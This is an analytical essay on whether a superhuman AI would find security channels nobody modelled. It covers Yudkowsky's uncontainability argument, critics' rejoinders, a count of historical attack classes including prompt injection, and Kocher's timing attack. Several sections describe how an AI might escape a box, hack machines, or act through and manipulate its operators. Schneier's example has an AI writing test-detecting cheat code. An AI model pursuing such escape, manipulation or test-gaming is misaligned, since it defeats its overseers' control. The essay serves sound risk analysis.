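# New attack classes and the argument that a superhuman hacker would find channels nobody modelled

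## Why might a smarter attacker find channels that defenders never modelled?

A program may work well for every honest user and still leak its data to someone who sends it an input no honest user would think of. Most attacks reuse methods that defenders have known for years, but researchers occasionally publish a new kind that defenders were not guarding against. In 1996 a cryptographer showed that the time a computer takes over a calculation can reveal a secret key. Return-oriented programming, published in 2007, lets an attacker assemble a malicious program from fragments of the software already on the machine. Rowhammer, published in 2014, changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring data. In 2018 several teams published speculative-execution attacks, which recover secrets from the traces left by work that processors do ahead of time and then discard.

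Some writers on AI risk argue from episodes like these that if human researchers keep finding channels nobody had modelled, a much more capable AI system would find others, and that defending a computer against every known attack would not make it safe from such a system. Critics answer that a well-built computer system interacts with the outside world at only a few points, and that physics limits what any attacker, however clever, can do through them. The question matters most for proposals to confine a powerful AI system inside a computer.

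### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break a security property of a system, which is a guarantee such as "only the owner can get in". An *exploit* is the sequence of inputs or actions that uses the flaw. If a window has a rusted catch, the catch is the vulnerability, and sliding a ruler into the frame to lift it is the exploit. Many software flaws look harmless until someone works out such a sequence. MIT's lecture notes on software security give a rule of thumb of one bug per thousand lines of code, and recommend treating any bug as a potential exploit, even in code with no obvious bearing on security.

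A *threat model* is the defender's list of what an attacker can do. For someone who buys a bicycle lock rated against bolt cutters, that list includes bolt cutters but probably not a battery-powered angle grinder. The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can affect or observe the system. For a house, that means the doors and windows, but also the letterbox and the neighbour who keeps a spare key.

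A *side channel* leaks information through a physical effect of a system's operation. For example, a burglar who sees an electricity meter barely turning for a week can guess that the family is away, though nobody installed the meter for that purpose. The *‘computer security’ directory* at gwern.net lists a stranger example that Guri published in 2024, in which a malicious program already on a computer with no network connection sends data out as faint sound from the screen's pixels.

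An *attack class* is a family of attacks that all break the same kind of assumption, whatever the product. A bicycle lock may be weaker against bolt cutters than its rating indicates, which is an ordinary defect. The argument about smarter attackers concerns a different case, in which the thief brings a tool the buyer never considered.

### Rich domains and cognitive uncontainability

The most developed form of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. He worked out its vocabulary around 2015 in short articles on the reference site Arbital. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions: its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones, and we can't easily use its rules, as far as we know them, to set absolute limits on what can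 happen there or what someone can achieve.

Chess shows why he needs both conditions. The game is far too big to search completely, but from its rules it is easy to establish some limits that matter. A bishop never leaves the colour of square it started on, however brilliant the player, and a beginner can be certain of this without knowing any strategy.

Most of the guarantees that hold for chess as an abstract game fail when people play it in a real room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real-world game: play the move most likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy him, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch the pieces while he looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. It also suggests forcing badly designed circuits to behave as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm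 did produce a circuit that worked as a radio. These options exist because the game depends on people and physical equipment that the rules of chess don't describe.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play, but it is easy to contain in the wider world because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the board.

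Uncontainability usually comes from superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. But Yudkowsky allows that an AI less competent than humans overall may also be unpredictable if it explores a part of the search space that humans handle badly. He makes an exception for domains small enough to search exhaustively, where greater intelligence gives no advantage. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as long as the perfect player cannot affect anything outside the game.

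In the case he calls *strong* uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we do not, and uses them to build strategies that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand running river water over its surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they lack the physics.

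Computer security has examples similar to the air conditioner. A programmer in 2010 who studied a Rowhammer program would have seen it read the same few places in memory repeatedly and write nothing to the data it was attacking. Unless the programmer knew how tightly manufacturers had packed the cells of memory chips, they would have had no reason to expect that data to change.

In the Arbital article on rich domains, Yudkowsky claims that any superintelligence with options more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle" (a machine that only reports which statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics) should have, from our point of view, at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable. He uses the figure to make the vague words "almost all" and "might be" more precise and to express how unsure we should be, but he does not derive it. The claim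 is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent could have strategies we cannot list and still lose.

In his working notes on the same article, he concedes that some interactions are not usable channels. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, for example, but we think no AI could isolate any effect of that pull that it could control. The argument therefore requires that the attacker can control the effects of some interactions, not just that everything in the world interacts with everything else.

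### How the argument treats hacking

Yudkowsky took a harsher tone in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), if built by anything like current methods, would kill everyone. In points 28 to 30 he restates uncontainability. He argues that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", that its outputs take effect through a world we only partly understand, and that any plan of real value to us will rest on facts we lack, so we cannot check it.

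Earlier in the list, in points 2 and 3, he more or less takes hacking for granted. He writes that a sufficiently capable system with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" will have no difficulty working its way up to overpowering capabilities. One of his examples of a dangerous system can get onto the Internet without authorisation and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. These points contain no separate argument that it could break into a carefully defended computer. He does reason from unknown mechanisms in point 36, where he reuses the air conditioner example, this time for the 13th century. The poorly understood system there is the human mind, with its optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. He concludes that keeping an AI in a box can work only for relatively weak systems, because "the human operators are not secure systems". A reader could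 accept this about minds and still think that a small, thoroughly checked program is a different sort of target.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an online supplement that discusses computer security more directly. In *Can we just pull the plug?* they write that humanity is "not very good at cybersecurity", and that a superintelligent adversary would know our vulnerabilities better than we do. Its operators might notice an escape attempt only once its code was already running elsewhere. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* adds that developers let AI systems run arbitrary code and that attackers regularly break the limits on it. Its notes cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. These findings are good evidence that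 people write such software carelessly, but not that attackers find channels nobody had modelled, because running code remotely is among the oldest aims in hacking.

The main argument on that page does not depend on any vulnerability. An AI on a computer buried in a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. If it can talk to a single person, Alice, so that she can build the technology it invents, she will have to take many steps that she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her. This argument would hold even if every computer were perfectly secure, so it should be kept separate from the claim about hacking, although the two are often made together.

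The supplement's best support for unmodelled channels comes from optical illusions. *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions* describes illusions, such as the "curvature blindness" illusion of about 2017, that researchers constructed using a modern understanding of the visual system. Fifty years earlier, nobody could have produced them except by unlikely accident. Human vision had not changed in the meantime, but better knowledge of it let researchers find inputs that it handles wrongly, as the argument predicts. However, an illusion makes people misjudge a drawing, which is far short of controlling what they do.

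### Schneier's version

In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2021) expects AI systems to find loopholes in social, economic and political systems as well as in computers, even without runaway growth in intelligence or evil intent. His reason is that AIs "look at more types of solutions than us" and lack the context that people take for granted. If you asked an engineer for control software that maximises a car's performance and still passes the emissions test, he could write a program that detects the test, but he would know he was cheating, as Volkswagen's engineers did before regulators caught the company in 2015. An AI might write the same program without knowing that it was a cheat. The fuller report behind the essay, *The Coming AI Hackers*, extends the word "hacking" to human brains.

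Schneier, unlike Yudkowsky, adds the condition that before an AI can optimise within a system, someone has to formalise all the system's rules in a way the computer can use, set a goal, and supply feedback on how well the AI is doing. Chess meets this condition, but most human institutions do not, and he thinks their ambiguity will help protect them in the near term. He expects trouble first in systems that are well specified and almost entirely digital, such as finance and the tax code.

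For flaws in a program's own logic, software seems to meet the condition better than anything else, since a program is already a formal object and a crash gives quick feedback. Side channels are different because the program's text doesn't describe the heat, sound or timing of a real chip. A searcher that had only the text could find a great many vulnerabilities without ever finding Rowhammer, which would require measurements of the hardware or a good physical model of it.

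He also expects AI hacking to favour the defence in the long run, because defenders can find and patch flaws before they deploy a system. He sees the danger as concentrated in the transition, while old systems remain in use. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) he did not accept the argument from superintelligence, writing that "we'll see any new security risks coming long before they get here". He relied on a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that less intelligent and merely annoying machines will arrive first. Yudkowsky denies this in *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that many problems will not appear at safe levels of capability, and that we do not get a second try at the dangerous levels.

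### The argument as premises

With the rhetoric removed, the argument has three premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Defenders rely on assumptions that they have not written down. This is the theme of Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue that separates imagining attacks and parrying them from defending against mistakes in your own assumptions. A merely paranoid programmer hides the password file in a specially protected part of the disk. Someone with the security mindset is bothered by having to assume that the file will stay unread. The similarly titled *Security Mindset*, a list of lessons by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computers for a living since 2000, has a blunter rule: a system does not have a protection that nobody explicitly designed into it. To test the premise, one could take systems with a published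 threat model, collect the attacks that later succeeded, and count how many used an ability missing from the model. If nearly all used a listed ability and a coding mistake, the premise would be true and not very important.

2. Attackers have repeatedly broken such assumptions. The evidence here is historical: when each new class appeared, and whether anyone had described it beforehand. A fair test also needs a denominator. Researchers publish the assumptions that fail, and hardly anyone writes a paper about one that held for thirty years.

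3. A more capable searcher breaks more of them. *AI safety mindset*, another of Yudkowsky's Arbital articles, extends the security engineer's picture of an adversary who looks for any flaw and gets creative about it to systems that may be smarter than we are. Of the three premises this is the hardest to test on past cases, because past attackers were all human. One could set successively stronger AI systems on the same hardened target and see whether the stronger ones find new classes, or only more instances of old ones, or whether the finds level off. It would also help to know whether the human discoveries came from cleverer people or from better instruments and longer access to the hardware.

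4. So safety against the known classes is not safety. A system that withstood capable attackers for a long time, or a proof that covered every input and every physical effect, would count against the conclusion for that system.

The conclusion can be read cautiously or boldly. The cautious reading is that resisting every known attack does not justify calling a system safe against a superhuman attacker. The premises support this fairly well, as does Yudkowsky's 1/3. The bold reading, which *AGI Ruin* adopts, is that the attacker will get through. This also requires that the particular system still has an unmodelled channel, and that the channel gives the attacker control, or at least a secret that leads to control. An attacker who breaks more assumptions in general will not necessarily break a particular one.

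### The rejoinder

Critics of the bold reading mostly dispute the claim that we cannot bound what happens, rather than the size of the search space. They say a system need not be as rich as the world around it. Engineers can give a computer one cable, a fixed message format and a program short enough to check completely, which leaves only a few channels for affecting it, each carrying limited energy and information. More intelligence does not raise those limits. An essay on the EA Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, applies the same reasoning to energy production, where the physics is so constrained and well understood that a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, as tic-tac-toe and the pebble show. In his notes on rich domains, he describes a line of research that tries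 to make an AI's domain narrow by drastically restricting its options, and says the difficulty is being sure enough that the domain is narrow to proceed. Much then depends on whether engineers can ever be confident that they have listed all of a machine's interactions with the world. The record before 1996 is evidence against such confidence, since many careful designers had left the duration of a calculation off their lists.

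## What counts as a new attack class, and how often does one appear?

The second premise is that attackers have repeatedly broken assumptions defenders never wrote down. This is a historical claim, so we should be able to count how often it has happened, but the count depends heavily on what counts as new. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, and each is new in the sense that nobody had reported it before.

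### Class, technique and instance

A new *instance* is one vulnerability of a known class in one product. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records disclosed flaws in specific products, while the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes abstract types of mistake (*SEEK*, 2026). If an overlong file name lets an attacker take over a photo viewer, that flaw gets its own CVE number and a CWE label shared with thousands of other flaws.

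A new *technique* is a new way of attacking within a known class, and it usually works on many products. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, James Kettle distinguishes techniques from single flaws using the example of Log4shell, a flaw in a popular logging library that sent administrators into emergency patching in December 2021. He says single flaws like it "typically age poorly", whereas JNDI injection, the technique behind it, can be reused on other systems.

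To count as a new *class*, an attack has to pass a harder test. It must have broken an assumption that competent defenders held at the time. Applying the test means stating the assumption in a sentence, finding evidence that careful people relied on it, and checking whether an earlier attack had already broken it. If one had, the new attack is at most a technique. The test specifies competent defenders to exclude attacks that only exploit carelessness. For example, logging in to a router with its factory password breaks an assumption its owner made, but not one that security engineers shared.

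Fault attacks clearly count as a new class. In September 1996 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, at the research company Bellcore, announced that a smart card that makes one arithmetic mistake while signing a message can reveal its secret key. Until then, engineers had treated such errors as a reliability problem. The RSA signature scheme uses a public number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. To save time, many cards calculate a signature in two halves, one modulo *p* and one modulo *q*, and then combine them. If a voltage glitch spoils only the second half, the faulty signature still agrees with the correct one modulo *p*, so the difference between the two is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*. The greatest common divisor of that difference and *N* is therefore *p*, which a computer can find almost instantly. Anyone who has *p* can work out *q* and then the key.

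Request smuggling, which researchers at the company Watchfire published in 2005, is harder to classify. Large websites often pass each request through two servers in a row. If the servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first. Web engineers had assumed that the servers would agree. But in 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham had described how a network monitor and the computer it protects can piece together the same traffic differently, so that an attack gets past the monitor undetected. Request smuggling is a new class if the broken assumption is that two web servers agree on where a request ends, but the class was seven years old if the assumption is that any two systems read the same message the same way.

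### How the grain changes the count

Whether almost any famous attack counts as a new class depends on how broadly one states the assumption it broke. In the 1960s, callers discovered that they could control long-distance equipment by whistling a 2,600-hertz tone into an American telephone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. This broke the assumption that user input is only data and never a command. That broad assumption also covers SQL injection (commands typed into a web form that reach the database), cross-site scripting (an attacker's code in somebody else's web page) and prompt injection (orders to a language model hidden in a text it was asked to process), which would make all three techniques in a class older than the personal computer. Stating the assumption separately for databases, browsers and language models would make them three classes.

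MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction. In its *CWE Glossary*, a *pillar* is the most abstract kind of mistake, such as "Incorrect Calculation". A *class* (a narrower use of the word than in "attack class") is typically independent of any language or technology. A *base* weakness has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it, and a *variant* belongs to a particular language, technology or type of product.

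Path traversal shows how much a count depends on the level of detail. The attacker supplies a file name containing directions such as "go up one folder" to reach files outside the folder the program was meant to serve. A count of attack classes has one entry for this, while MITRE's *Comprehensive CWE Dictionary* has three base weaknesses and 16 variants, many of which differ only in the direction of the slashes or the number of dots.

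MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) gives a total of 956 weaknesses in version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, released on October 28, 2026. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Views* describes a view for software developers with about 400 of them, and another that puts every weakness into one of 22 categories. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE 1000* lists ten pillars at the top of the catalogue. MITRE's catalogue therefore supports a count of ten, 22 or nearly a thousand kinds of weakness.

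The levels also don't form a strict hierarchy. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026) notes that many entries break the order from pillar down to variant, and an entry may have several parents, so adding up the branches counts some weaknesses more than once. MITRE renamed its "categories" as "groupings" in version 5.0 because users kept confusing them with classes.

A very coarse count can leave out old and important attacks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of ten risks for web applications. Its 2025 edition covers 248 CWE entries, but according to *CWE-bench* (2026), it omits most errors in handling memory, including the out-of-bounds write, the mistake behind the classic buffer overflow.

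The catalogue's growth is a poor measure of how often new attack classes are discovered, because it mostly reflects the cataloguers' work. MITRE's *Differences between Version 1.8.1 and Version 1.9* gives a total of 658 weaknesses in 2010. The total reached 808 in September 2019 and 916 by the end of 2020. The jump came after MITRE decided in October 2019 to extend the catalogue to hardware, citing Rowhammer and the speculative-execution attacks among its reasons. A single release in 2020 added 20 hardware weaknesses. In the nearly six years since, the total has grown by only 40.

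Many of the new entries in MITRE's catalogue describe old mistakes. Version 5.0, for example, added one for finished chips that behave differently from the simulation their designers tested, and MITRE presents it as filling a gap. New classes can also wait years for a proper place in the catalogue. An early draft filed request smuggling only under "Web Problems", and MITRE later wrote that this kept researchers from seeing how it related to anything else.

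### A timeline

Each date below is when the attack was first publicly described as an attack. The last column applies the coarser version of the test. It shows whether anyone had already broken the assumption when it is stated without naming a product, language or protocol.

| Year | Attack class | Assumption it broke | New in general terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Buffer overflow | Data copied into memory stays inside the space reserved for it | Yes |
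| 1973 | Covert channel | Programs can communicate only through the means provided for it | Yes |
| 1974 | Race between check and use | What the system has checked stays the same until the system uses it | Yes |
| 1985 | Screen emissions | Reading a screen requires a view of it | Yes |
| 1988 | Confused deputy | A program with special authority uses it only for its intended purpose | Yes |
| 1996 | Timing attack | The time a calculation takes reveals nothing about the key | Yes |
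| 1996 | Fault attack | A wrong answer reveals nothing secret | Yes |
| 1998 | Monitor evasion | Two systems that receive the same message read it the same way | Yes |
| 1998 | Padding oracle | Rejecting a badly formed encrypted message reveals nothing about its contents | Yes |
| 1998 | SQL injection | A database treats what a visitor types as data | No (telephone tones) |
| 1999 | Format string | Text passed to a printing function can only be printed | No (telephone tones) |
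| 2000 | Cross-site scripting | A page from a trusted site runs only that site's code | No (telephone tones) |
| 2005 | Request smuggling | Two web servers agree on where a request ends | No (monitor evasion) |
| 2007 | Return-oriented programming | An attacker who cannot add code can only call functions already present | Yes |
| 2008 | Server-side request forgery | A request from inside the network comes from someone entitled to make it | No (confused deputy) |
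| 2009 | Unsafe deserialisation | Rebuilding a saved object only restores its data | No (telephone tones) |
| 2014 | Rowhammer | Reading memory does not change the data next to it | Yes |
| 2018 | Speculative execution | Work that a processor discards leaves no readable trace | Yes |
| 2022 | Prompt injection | A model asked to process a text will not take orders from it | No (telephone tones) |

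Years often pass between the first description of an attack class and the first serious damage. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force describes a routine that copies data without properly checking addresses, which lets a user overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. The Morris worm, which spread across the early Internet in November 1988, used the same kind of error in a Unix network service. Butler Lampson's 1973 note on covert channels, also well ahead of its time, pointed out that a program forbidden to send messages could still signal to an accomplice by varying how heavily it loaded the computer.

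Some of the dates are open to argument. University of Wisconsin researchers found a format-string crash around 1989 while feeding random characters to Unix programs, but they treated it as a reliability problem, and the first public exploit came ten years later. Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on encrypted web connections counts here as the first padding oracle, although many cryptographers use the name for the version Serge Vaudenay published in 2002. Security researchers were discussing unsafe deserialisation in Java before Stefan Esser demonstrated it in PHP in 2009, and few administrators worried about it until 2015. A 1995 trick that made file-transfer servers open connections on an outsider's behalf could fairly be called the first server-side request forgery. Choosing a different date would move an attack by a few years, and occasionally into another decade.

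Prompt injection is the most debatable "No". Riley Goodside publicised it in September 2022, and Simon Willison gave it its name the same month. MITRE's title for it, ["Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting"]

MITRE's entry for prompt injection, added in November 2024, puts it in the same family as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. But there is a good case for treating it as a separate class. A programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never confuses them. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it keep them apart.

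### The rate per decade

A strict count takes only the rows marked "Yes". A loose count takes every row and adds a few other named attacks that practitioners would put beside them:

- Power analysis (1998) reads a key from the electricity a chip draws.
- Cross-site request forgery (2001) makes a victim's browser send requests the victim never intended.
- Clickjacking (2008) hides a sensitive button under a harmless one.
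- Server-side template injection (2015) slips commands into the software that assembles web pages.
- Web cache deception (2017) tricks a site into storing a private page where others can fetch it.
- Prototype pollution (2018) changes the defaults that every object in a JavaScript program inherits.
- Dependency confusion (2021) gets a company's build system to download an attacker's package in place of an internal one of the same name.

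| Decade | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 3 |
| 1980s | 2 | 2 |
| 1990s | 4 | 7 |
| 2000s | 1 | 7 |
| 2010s | 2 | 5 |
| 2020s, to October 2026 | 0 | 2 |

The strict count is twelve in about 55 years, or 2.2 per decade, with no clear trend. It includes none from the 2020s, but the numbers are too small to establish a decline. If new classes arrived at random at a constant 0.22 a year, the chance of seeing none in 6.8 years would be e^(−0.22 × 6.8), or about 22%. Counting prompt injection as a class would also fill the gap. The total would fall to ten or eleven if the assumption were worded as "a computer gives away information only through its outputs", because timing attacks would then merge with screen emissions, and perhaps with speculative execution too.

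The loose count rises until the 2000s and then falls somewhat. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because researchers can take years to recognise an attack as a new class. The count also depends on which names one adds, and a web specialist would add more than a cryptographer. Five to seven new classes a decade since 1990 is a reasonable estimate, and "roughly flat" describes both series better than "rising" or "falling".

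At the strict rate, there is about an 89% chance that at least one new class will appear somewhere in computing in any ten-year period. Anyone designing a system to stay secure for a decade should therefore expect a new class to appear, though perhaps not one that affects their system. Prompt injection doesn't threaten a machine that runs no language model, and Rowhammer works only on a particular kind of memory chip. This rate is enough to support the cautious reading of the argument, that resisting all known attacks does not make a system safe. The bold reading depends on the much higher rate that a superhuman searcher might achieve, which we can't estimate from the human record.

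### The yearly list of web techniques

Web security researchers have voted each year since 2006 on the best new hacking techniques, and the nominations give a second, much finer-grained series. PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, now runs the vote. Kettle, its director of research, reports 63 nominations for 2025, about the same as in 2022 and 2023. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*, he counted 121, of which 103 passed his filter for relevance and novelty. He suggests the number may have dropped in 2025 because everyone "got distracted by AI". Apart from 2024, this series is also roughly flat.

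None of the ten winners for 2025 is a new class by the broken-assumption test. Vladislav Korchagin won first place for new ways to exploit server-side template injection when the site doesn't display the result. He adapted old SQL injection methods to make the site include the result in its error messages. Third place went to a way of making a hidden server-side request forgery visible by sending the server through a loop of redirects. Two others are side channels that let one website learn something about a visitor's dealings with another, one from the length of a response and the other from the order in which Chrome opens its connections. Kettle names the rise of side channels as the year's main trend. The ninth entry concerns a feature of the newer web protocol HTTP/2, and Kettle remarks that "old flaws" resurface in fresh code whenever a new protocol emerges. The tenth, on programs that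 interpret the same input differently, belongs in the same class as monitor evasion from 1998.

The nominations are much the same. By January 9, 2026, Kettle had listed 45 with one-line summaries. About nine mainly concern a single product or service, such as Microsoft SharePoint or Google's Gemini, and so count as instances. The other 36 are techniques. Farzan Karimi calls one of them a "new web exploit class" in its title. He reached some 1,800 companies' livestreams through a chain of internal services that didn't check his identity. Defenders have long known that a service without a login check is open to anyone, so his find fails the test for a new class, although the way he located the chain may well be a useful technique. Another reader might sort five or six entries differently between techniques and instances, but none of the 45 has a good claim to be a new class.

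Kettle asks for methods that others can reuse, which discourages people from nominating single flaws. That bias should not keep new attack classes off the list. Dependency confusion, one of the better candidates for a new class in recent years, took first place for 2021. But the list covers only the web, so it would never have included Rowhammer or speculative execution.

### Allowing for research effort

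If far more people are now searching, a flat rate of new attack classes means that each person finds fewer on average. Nobody appears to have measured the total effort, but two rough proxies suggest it has grown. The number of papers accepted at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference in the field, grew roughly sixfold between 2014 and 2024. Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape*, a study sponsored by the security company F5 Labs, reports that the CVE list of known vulnerabilities began with 321 entries in 1999 and now grows by hundreds every week, which means at least ten thousand a year. This second figure reflects output and reporting habits as much as effort, since companies that once fixed flaws quietly now publish them.

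The strict count did not grow with either proxy. It has two entries for the ten years to 2014 (return-oriented programming and Rowhammer) and one for the ten years to 2024. By these proxies, each new class now takes many times more research than it did in the 1990s, when a handful of cryptographers produced several in three years.

Cyentia also reports that the number of distinct CWE weaknesses among a month's disclosures rose from 20 to more than 130 in a decade. Growth in the number of disclosures could produce such a rise by itself, because a larger sample contains more kinds even when the population it comes from stays the same. Those weaknesses already had entries in the CWE catalogue, so the extra disclosures were mostly of known kinds.

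## Were timing attacks and return-oriented programming foreseeable?

Counting new attack classes doesn't tell us whether anyone could have predicted them. An attack can come as a surprise because nobody knew some fact about how the machine behaves, because people knew the fact but had not worked out how far an attacker could take it, or because nobody had a motive to look. The difference matters for the argument about smarter attackers because better reasoning can show how far an attacker could take a known fact, but discovering a new fact usually requires measurement. Timing attacks and return-oriented programming are useful cases because the people involved left unusually full written records.

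### How the duration of a calculation gives away a key

In the RSA and Diffie-Hellman encryption systems, a computer raises a number *y* to a secret power *x* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. An eavesdropper can often see *y*, because it comes from the incoming message. Because *x* is far too large to multiply *y* by itself *x* times, the computer writes *x* in binary and works through the digits from the left. For each digit after the first, it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by *y*.

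Suppose *x* is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The computer starts with *y*. The second digit is 1, so it squares and then multiplies by *y*, which gives *y*³. The third is 0, so it only squares, which gives *y*⁶. The last is 1, so it squares and multiplies, which gives *y*¹³. That makes three squarings and two multiplications. If *x* were 11, or 1011 in binary, the computer would do the same number of each in a different order.

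Counting operations could reveal that a secret exponent contains three 1s in binary, but not whether it is 13 or 11. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, wrote that intuition might suggest a leak of about this size. His attack recovers the whole key, because the time a computer takes to multiply two large numbers depends slightly on the numbers. An attacker who knows the message and the software can predict which messages will make a particular multiplication slow.

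Suppose the attacker knows that the first digit is 1 and wants the second. At that point, the computer multiplies *y*² by *y* if the second digit is 1 and skips the multiplication if it is 0. For each of several messages, the attacker predicts how long the multiplication would take and subtracts the prediction from the measured total. The times below are invented and are in microseconds. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a low variance means the numbers are close together.

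| Message | Predicted time of *y*² × *y* | Total if *x* is 13 | After subtracting | Total if *x* is 11 | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 58 | 48 | 59 | 49 |
| B | 14 | 64 | 50 | 61 | 47 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 50 | 61 | 51 |
| D | 14 | 62 | 48 | 59 | 45 |
| Variance | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If the computer performed the multiplication, subtracting its time removes one source of variation, and the variance falls from 5 to 1. If it did not, the attacker has subtracted numbers unrelated to the totals, and the variance rises from 1 to 5. The attacker keeps whichever guess lowers the variance and moves on to the next digit with the same measurements. A wrong guess spoils every later prediction, so the variance stops falling and the attacker knows to go back.

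Kocher tested the variance method on a widely available cryptographic toolkit running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A complete calculation took about 420 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds, less than 0.1% of the average. With 250 timings, the method picked the correct step over an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%.

Adding random delays is a poor defence, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system with 1,000 timings when its running time varies by 10 milliseconds. Random delays that vary by a full second would raise that number to about ten million, but would add several seconds to each operation. Kocher proposed a better defence, *blinding*, in which the computer disguises each message with a secret random number so the attacker can no longer predict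 anything about the calculation.

### How Kocher found it

Paul Kocher was 22, had just finished a biology degree at Stanford, and had planned to become a vet. In *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (Yost, 2023), he describes how he discovered timing attacks. As a boy he had learned to program small computers with almost no software on them, and he later spent two summers at RSA Data Security writing fast versions of encryption algorithms. That work taught him that multiplications and memory accesses take varying amounts of time. He was also reading papers on how to break ciphers, but their methods needed billions or trillions of messages and far more computing power than he had. Timing gave him correlations strong enough to find keys from dozens to thousands of operations. He invented none of the mathematics, which he had learned in an undergraduate statistics course.

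Kocher told Yost that he couldn't remember exactly how he connected these things, and that in hindsight the attack seems fairly obvious. He thinks other people missed it because each worked on only one part of the system. One specialist designs an algorithm and assumes it will run inside a sealed box, a programmer turns it into software, and an engineer designs the chip. He had a little experience of each job, so he could ask how the hardware affected the algorithm's secrecy.

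Kocher demonstrated the attack at a university seminar on November 29, 1995, and released a draft on December 10. In *Announce*, his message to the cypherpunks, a cryptography and privacy mailing list, Kocher (1995) said that Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, had already paid him a $1,000 bounty. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous the timing attack was. Matt Blaze (1995), in *Paul Kocher's timing attack*, called it "brutally clever". In Markoff (1995), *Secure Digital Transactions Just Got a Little Less Secure*, he said that everyone building such systems would have to reconsider them. The same article quoted Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, who found the attack interesting but hard to mount, and the chief executive of RSA Data Security, who considered it more theoretical than real. Schneier said the attack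 seemed obvious once you had read the paper. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Timing Attacks* (1995), one participant asked whether the attack worked only in a lab, since network delays would hide the small timing differences. Another replied that smart cards would be easier targets because they are slow and do little else.

Timing attacks can work over a network, contrary to what sceptics believed. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a web server's private key by timing about a million decryptions from another machine. The server's encryption library already offered a defence, blinding, but the web server software did not turn it on.

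Specialists had known for years that timing could leak secrets. Cipher's *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), a news item in a newsletter for security researchers, reported that these researchers had long worried about timing channels, but that most vendors and many in the field had dismissed them as insignificant. Burt Kaliski, the chief scientist at RSA Laboratories, wrote in *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems* (1996) that earlier attacks either recovered only part of a key or needed the timing of individual steps, whereas Kocher could recover a complete key from the total running time. Kocher therefore broke the assumption, held by competent people, that timing revealed too little about the key to matter, rather than the stronger assumption that it revealed nothing.

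### What governments already knew

Governments had studied leaks from cipher machines for half a century before Kocher's paper. Much of this history comes from Jeffrey Friedman's *TEMPEST* (1972), an article in a classified journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which later released it with some sections removed. TEMPEST was the NSA's cover name for the problem of signals escaping from equipment as it processes secrets.

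During the Second World War, Bell Telephone supplied the US military with a device that encrypted messages by mixing them with a random key. A researcher testing one noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, whose officers doubted that anyone could use the effect in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from the Signal Corps' cipher centre, and recorded for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

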